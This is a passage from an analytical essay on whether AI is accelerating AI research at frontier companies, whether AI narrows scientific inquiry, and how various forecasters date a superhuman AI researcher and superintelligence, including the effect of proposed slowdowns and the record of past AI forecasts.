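| OpenAI's survey, as Tadepalli interprets it | 1.3 times | Using GPT-5.2 |
| Code merged at Anthropic in spring 2026, as Kwa interprets it | About 2.5 times | Working without AI |
| What a doubling of Anthropic's pace would require, according to Cotra | About 10 times | Working before AI sped research up |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 times | Working without AI |

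Some of the gap could reflect improvements between spring and autumn. According to Infobae's report on Anthropic's October securities filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. Under Kwa's formula, that would mean a 6.7-fold speed-up. But the value of the code is unlikely to have risen more than fivefold in one quarter, so either Anthropic counted differently or much of the new code was worth little. Kwa gives examples of barely useful code at METR, such as rewriting a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check.

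Self-reports are especially weak evidence. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff do now, and the tools were much worse, but the experiment shows that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect.

### Catching up

Google's recovery also seems hard to explain if AI assistance determines which company leads. In spring 2026, Tadepalli considered Google DeepMind's best public model far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. By November, Google's Gemini 4 models were competitive again, although its published results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If better internal models greatly accelerate research, a company with worse ones should have fallen further behind.

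Tadepalli admits that Google may still trail on unreleased models. Google also has enormous computing resources, which could have made up for weaker AI assistance. That would fit the view that experimental compute matters at least as much as AI labour.

In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may instead have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which benefited Anthropic a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that acceleration, because the agents were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025.

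If so, the acceleration would be a one-time increase in pace, not the start of a loop in which AI keeps speeding up its own development. This would also be a small piece of evidence about barriers between companies, because a leading company would have taken about a year to reproduce a rival's gain, even though DeepSeek had published a method for training reasoning models in January 2025.

METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the *current* acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that attribution. Benchmark data from the next year should help show which explanation is right, because the faster pace should stay roughly constant under nostalgebraist's explanation but keep rising if improving AI assistance is the cause.

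OpenAI's pretraining gains are harder to explain as a late benefit of reasoning models, because they are measured on the base model before any reasoning. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. It also reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing the company's major results in mathematics.

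Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. The contrast is large partly because the earlier period was unusually slow. At 0.022 a year, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI released both models between 2022 and March 2023. Base models must therefore have improved very little for most of the next three years. At the 2026 rate, the same improvement would take about six months, which is fast but not unprecedented.

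The record confirms that something changed in 2026 at a company other than Anthropic, but it does not support METR's estimate of AI's share because it does not show the cause.

The public evidence is consistent with AI speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.7. Even a large speed-up would not show that the barriers were lifting, but it would shorten the delay they cause. If AI doubled the pace of everything, the 1.6-year delay calculated earlier for a field at 70% efficiency would fall to about ten months. There would also be half as much time for the barriers to lift before superintelligence arrived.

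### Could AI make research narrower?

AI may help individual researchers while making their field less varied. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, Nature, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders more than a year earlier. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

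These results fit the economic theory of why fields narrow. AI tools are most useful where data are plentiful, so scientists who want the benefits move to those areas, and questions with little data get less attention.

The contraction in topics is modest, however, and ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools, which could skew the comparison. Most of the papers also come from a time when scientists used AI to analyse images or predict molecular structures, before it could propose its own projects. The study covers the natural sciences, so applying it to AI research is an inference. Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science papers were growing more similar, but that trend began well before ChatGPT, so it cannot settle the question either.

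Language models could narrow research more directly through what they recommend. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2024), Algaba and colleagues asked models to suggest references for recent AI papers. The models favoured highly cited papers even more than the papers' own reference lists did. This weakens the hopeful version of the Diaconis story, because a model could have read the obscure Soviet paper and still recommended the well-known American one.

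Language models have a similar problem with new ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language research, and only about 200 per topic were distinct. Yet expert reviewers rated the best of the AI's ideas as more novel than ideas from human researchers. An idea can seem novel to someone who reads it once, even if the model would suggest it to everyone who asked.

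Today's models are much better than those of 2024, and the mathematical results show that they can produce ideas that surprise specialists. But better models do not necessarily produce more varied ideas, so if a thousand research groups ask the same model what to try next, they may all get the same excellent suggestion.

A company that replaces people with copies of one model can become more likely to miss a valuable idea. Suppose each researcher, whether a person or a model, has a 10% chance of recognising the value of a neglected idea. If twenty people judge independently, the chance that at least one recognises it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If twenty copies of a model always reach the same judgement, the chance is only 10%, and adding another thousand copies does not improve it.

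Real copies fall in between, because models choose their words partly at random and a company can give copies different instructions, reading lists or experimental results. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether groups of similar models can gain from diversity as groups of people do.

Using models from several companies might help less than expected. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Nearly all the answers fell into two groups, the larger comparing time to a river. The overlap included American and Chinese models, so a political split between the two countries does not guarantee that their AI systems will produce different research ideas.

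Designing experiments is very different from writing metaphors, because experimental results can correct a shared prejudice. A company could measure the problem in its own research by giving one group of copies of an AI model identical instructions and another group deliberately different ones, then counting how many distinct ideas from each group survive testing. It would have to give up some experiments that its best model rated as more promising, the same sacrifice human researchers have been reluctant to make.

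## When do forecasters expect superintelligence, and what do they assume about research?

Most people who expect superintelligence within a few years expect AI to take over AI research first. In November 2026, several of them moved their predicted dates much earlier, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. Surveys of larger groups, all conducted before that estimate, give dates around the middle of the century.

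### Current forecasts

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, an AI system better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

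Three days later, Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. After making this prediction, he interviewed Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback and had recently joined OpenAI's board (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if companies did not slow down.

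*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives the same outcome a chance above 50%.

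The later dates come from groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from a spring 2026 panel that included superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, summarises prediction markets and the latest large survey of AI researchers, which dates from 2023.

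| Forecaster | Date made | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Prediction markets, according to Sarma and colleagues | Early 2026 | AGI, under various definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s | Varies by question |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It happens this century |
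| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047 | It happens this century |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None stated |
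| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1/3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No collective slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |

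### Why the dates are hard to compare

An SAR only has to be good at AI research, so it could exist before AI can run a hospital or argue a case in court. The researchers' survey, by contrast, asked about every task, including physical ones. Erdil's own forecasts also depend on the range of tasks. He gives a 20% chance of AI surpassing every expert before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040.

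Different milestones do not explain all of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile, which is a lower standard than beating the top experts. If TED-AI arrived in 2027, AI would also meet the panel's standard in nearly every occupation by then, yet the panel's medians are about twenty years later. A single occupation where AI lags could account for some of that gap, because the panel's question covers "every" occupation and TED-AI covers "virtually all" tasks. But most of the gap looks like a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

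Forecasters also express uncertainty in different ways. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, while Christiano gave a probability for a single year. If that probability stayed at one third each year until superintelligence arrived, the cumulative probability would pass 50% after about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. Christiano did not say that the yearly probability would stay constant, so this is only a rough way to compare the two kinds of forecast.

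The panel's dates are earlier because they are conditional on the milestone arriving this century. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never, their median without that condition is the date when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5% rather than 50%, which could be decades later.

The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. The 2023 survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. But the median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time the economy needs to adopt new technology. However, the survey told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, so the wording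 probably explains most of the 69-year difference. That difference is three times as large as the gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The group's simpler methods extend the trend in a measure of AI's contribution to research until it reaches the level an SAR would need. A version from August 2026, for example, forecasts the automated coder, an earlier milestone at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

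Let *U* be the factor by which AI speeds up coding today, *U*\* the factor at the milestone and *d* the time in which *U* − 1 doubles. The method subtracts 1 because a factor of 1 means that AI gives no help. Then

months to the milestone = *d* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central guesses in August were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. The gain over unaided speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and ends in May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.5, the milestone would arrive one doubling later, in October 2028. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, it would arrive in November 2027. The forecast is therefore less sensitive to exaggerated reports of how much AI helps now than to errors about how fast that help is growing.

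In November, Lifland and colleagues applied several methods to the SAR:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
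| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
| Filter the full AI Futures Model to match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

"Research taste" here means skill at choosing which experiments to run. This method gives one date when the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs and another when it doesn't. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips, which is one of the main points in dispute.

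These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less convincing than it looks. Several use data from Anthropic, including subjective ratings by the company's staff and models. If Anthropic is unusual, or the ratings are too generous, several methods would be wrong in the same direction. However, most of the simple methods leave out the extra acceleration that further automation would bring, so their dates are too late if the trends are right.

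The filtered model uses simulations from the full AI Futures Model, which vary assumptions such as how quickly research taste improves. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026, the figure they derived from METR's report. In those simulations, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. When they also required the factor to be only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later because the remaining simulations were growing more slowly.

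Few simulations pass this filter. Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, fewer than 4% had reached an acceleration of 1.7 by November. Those that pass are therefore extreme. In the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own.

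The filter also treats the estimate of 1.7 as certain. Suppose instead that METR would report something like it 80% of the time if the true figure were that high, and 10% of the time if it were lower. These percentages are invented, but they show the effect. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% would then conclude that there was only a 25% chance of the true figure being so high:

0.04 × 0.8 ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.25

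Lifland and colleagues did not fully trust their model, and then looked for mistakes in it. That is reasonable, since METR had seen data from inside Anthropic that the model did not include. But a forecaster who gives METR's estimate less weight should expect an SAR later than the filtered model predicts.

### From AI research to everything else

To get from an SAR in 2027 to TED-AI before 2028, AI researchers would have to produce systems that surpass lawyers, doctors and managers within months. Tadepalli objects that METR's report is not evidence for this step, because it covers only AI's contribution to AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that automation of other work will quickly follow, since AI companies would still need data from other fields. Tadepalli finds this plausible but does not claim to have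 settled the question.

The doubt is well founded. An AI researcher can run a small training experiment in a day and measure the result automatically. A manager who chooses a strategy may wait six months to learn whether it worked, and even then may not know why. If mastering a skill took ten consecutive rounds of feedback, an AI would need ten days to master AI research and five years to master management, however fast it could think. Companies could shorten this by learning from many managers at once or from records of past decisions, but only if they could get those records.

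As of August 2026, the AI Futures Model largely left this problem out, implicitly assuming that progress on data kept pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen the forecasts slightly, especially where AI-generated data could not replace real data. Brendan Halstead, another member of the team, set a six-month minimum for the move from automated coding to TED-AI in about a quarter of the simulations to allow for unknown delays.

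The main argument on the other side, which Patel attributes to Christiano, is that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that humans would have very little chance of competing with it. It would also learn well from experience once it was out in the world. People can learn a profession from far fewer examples than today's models need, which shows that better learning methods are possible, and an SAR's job would be to find them. Whether it could do so within months is unknown.

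In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

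That last argument concerns different institutions from the ones that organise AI research. A hospital that takes ten years to change its procedures would delay the benefits of superintelligence, but would not by itself stop a company from building it. However, if AI needs experience in hospitals to learn medicine, a hospital that is slow to adopt AI would also slow the supply of data, and so delay TED-AI itself.

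A narrow research community may also matter most at the step to TED-AI, because somebody has to judge whether a legal argument or a treatment plan is good, and AI researchers are not qualified to do it. A narrow field could therefore reach an SAR without trouble and then slow down. This is an inference, and AI companies can hire lawyers and doctors to grade answers. Critics of the field usually ask for a different kind of help. They want linguists and neuroscientists to contribute theories of intelligence, which the companies may not need.

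### Do any forecasts include the research community?

The AI Futures Model has no input for disciplinary breadth or international collaboration. Its nearest substitute is research taste, which measures how good a researcher's judgement is rather than how much it differs from other people's. In August 2026, Lifland's central estimate was that the best researchers choose experiments about four times as well as the median researcher.

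Other countries appear in these forecasts mainly as competitors. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, puts a fictional leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Lifland and colleagues expect that China could steal the method for training an SAR, and Christiano has the same worry. Theft spreads ideas across borders, but neither forecast considers whether American and Chinese researchers would have made faster progress by working together.

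Of the individual forecasters, Patel comes closest to including disciplinary breadth. Much of Patel's case is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI now excels, where persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields uncover results that people missed. On this view, AI will find good research ideas that humans have overlooked. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier because others had already identified many of the necessary ideas.

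The example is only moderately strong, because connections between existing ideas are easy to see in hindsight and Douglas has not finished writing up the argument. Most of the transformer's ingredients also came from within AI, so the example is better evidence that researchers overlooked connections in their own field than that they needed other disciplines. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. The essay answers that AI solved a famous problem in mathematics without that ability, and that AI companies care more about results than theory. This is a good answer if existing methods can reach superintelligence, but not if someone has to ask a new question first.

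In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Patel agrees with critics that today's models cannot simply automate all white-collar work, because they lack basic abilities to learn. The forecast therefore depends on automated research fixing a weakness that human researchers have not yet fixed.

Genewein and colleagues describe four possible paths from AGI to superintelligence: scaling AGI up, changing the paradigm, combining many AI systems into a collective, and recursive self-improvement. They don't give a date. Their list of bottlenecks doesn't include the research community. They do call for a global, interdisciplinary effort, but to prepare for superintelligence rather than build it.

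In Genewein and colleagues' framework, a narrow research community could still delay a change of paradigm, though it should make little difference to scaling. They say that progress under the current paradigm might continue until at least the end of the decade, or might reach its natural limits by then. Narrowness would slow progress mainly in the second case.

Surveys leave more room for such considerations, because respondents can take anything into account. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the institute's panel, which includes policy researchers as well as AI scientists and industry leaders. In the latest round, the institute also asked the panel which factors would enable or block AGI. But a single median date does not show how much weight respondents gave to institutions, or whether they expected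 institutions to change.

Most forecasts therefore include the barriers only because the past trends they use already reflect them. By the earlier rough calculation, a field at 70% efficiency progresses at about 86% of full speed, so lifting the barriers immediately could shorten any forecast based on its current pace by about 14%. That is about eight weeks if superintelligence is 13 months away, and more than three years if it is 24 years away, the median expert forecast for the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone. People with long timelines thus have more reason to care about how AI research is organised, provided that the barriers slow progress rather than block it.

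### What would a slowdown do to the dates?

The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if AI companies move as fast as they can, though it hopes they will move more slowly. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause or slowdown, followed by an international agreement. The group's July plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 and relies on a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. According to Axios, companies in several countries would scale up slowly, perhaps over a decade rather than one year, and would be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work.

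Christiano proposes a shorter pause, aimed instead at preventing theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can secure them. Unsophisticated intruders had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have taken most of their algorithmic work. If a company later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and pull ahead. Securing the algorithms would take at least several months, and possibly six to twelve. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and conceded that few people share his view.

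Both proposals would delay superintelligence, but they would have opposite effects on secrecy. The 2040 plan would let researchers around the world learn from each other's methods, while better security would make it harder for ideas to leave a company. The 2040 plan also requires governments to cooperate. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about the dates, both told Patel that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

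A slowdown seems possible but unlikely. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, including voluntary pacing by companies and government orders, would delay TED-AI by a year or more. Oscar combined the panel's estimates with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

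A delay that probably won't happen can still move the median a lot. Suppose pacing delays TED-AI past the date in question in 19% of possible futures. For the overall chance to reach 50%, about 62% of the remaining futures must have produced TED-AI by that date, since 0.5 ÷ 0.81 is about 0.62. The median therefore moves to what used to be the 62nd percentile, which can be many months later when a forecast is spread over several years.

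The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is near or far. But rapid progress might frighten governments into acting, or leave them no time to negotiate. If governments act mainly when progress is fast, pacing would remove some of the earliest possible dates and make the median later.

### How good have AI forecasts been?

Early forecasts were poor. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) found that experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive closely resembled those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed. More than a third of forecasters said it was roughly 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

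One of their case studies is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. Its organisers expected ten people to make significant advances in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. They were among the best-qualified people in the world, but they were wrong by decades. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly argued in 1965 that progress was about to stall. This is evidence in favour of outsiders, but it is weak because it is a single famous success. Dreyfus had also belittled computer chess, and he lost a game to a chess program in 1967.

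The long forecasts in the table fit the old pattern. The 2023 survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts both put their milestones 24 years away, and the superforecasters said 21. This gives some reason to suspect that people who don't know choose a date that feels comfortably far off, though it could be a coincidence. Forecasts of 2027 cannot have that fault, but they could easily have others.

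Expert forecasts have also changed quickly. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012–2013, found a median forecast of about 2040 for AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents expected superintelligence within thirty years after that. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for a stricter standard, AI that could do every task, moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. A thirteen-year change in one year suggests that respondents had not been following a stable method. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five by 2025.

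Sarma and colleagues argue that these shifts are more convincing because different methods have moved in the same direction. But forecasters all read the same news. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, Patel and Christiano all cited METR's report, so a mistake in it would affect all three. The review also finds that forecasting relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and recommends adding cognitive scientists, historians of technology and others. Forecasters may therefore share the narrowness that critics see in the people trying to build superintelligence.

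Short-term forecasts are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had reason to favor this result, because he had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also found that his own forecasts had underestimated progress.

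How accurate the forecasts look, however, depends on when they are graded. Epoch AI found that forecasters had overestimated progress on benchmarks during 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, judged that progress that year ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. Someone who graded forecasts at the start of 2026 would have concluded that the optimists had overestimated the pace of progress. By October, the optimists' forecasts looked more accurate because progress had sped up.

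Someone can be right about benchmarks and still be wrong about superintelligence. Epoch AI notes that people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. But people who agree about benchmarks can disagree about what those benchmarks measure, and this disagreement accounts for a large part of the difference between Lifland's timelines and those of Erdil's company, Mechanize.

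The AI Futures team has revised its forecasts in both directions. *AI 2027* told a story in which superintelligence arrived in 2027, but this was the single most likely year and not the authors' median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" one. Kokotajlo's own central forecasts have moved as follows:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Central forecast |
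|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| About the end of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 |

Although the milestones differ, Kokotajlo's dates clearly moved later for about a year and a half, then earlier throughout 2026. Revisions in both directions are better than steady revisions in one, because a forecaster who can predict their next revision should have made it already. But changes this large also show that the data only loosely constrain the forecasts.

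Some of the changes came from judgement rather than new measurements. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that Kokotajlo had required an automated coder to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years. He reduced this to one year because he was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He also estimated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every four months. If that rate held, the lower requirement alone would bring the date forward by about six months, more than a third of the total revision.

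The AI Futures Project's revision at the end of 2025 looks worst in hindsight. It moved the forecast for automated coding three to five years later than in the previous model, largely because the team now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. If METR's estimate is right, that help arrived within a year, much faster than even Kokotajlo's version of the new model had predicted. The team deserves credit for publishing predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, but a model that gave such an outcome less than a 4% chance in August is not a strong basis for confident forecasts in November.

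The AI Futures Project's forecast will soon face a clearer test. If 2028 begins with no SAR and companies have not deliberately slowed down, the group will have been wrong about what it considered likely. If companies have slowed down, nobody will be able to score the forecast because its condition will not have been met. Events in the next few years could show that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel greatly underestimated the pace of progress, but it will take decades to learn whether the panel overestimated it.
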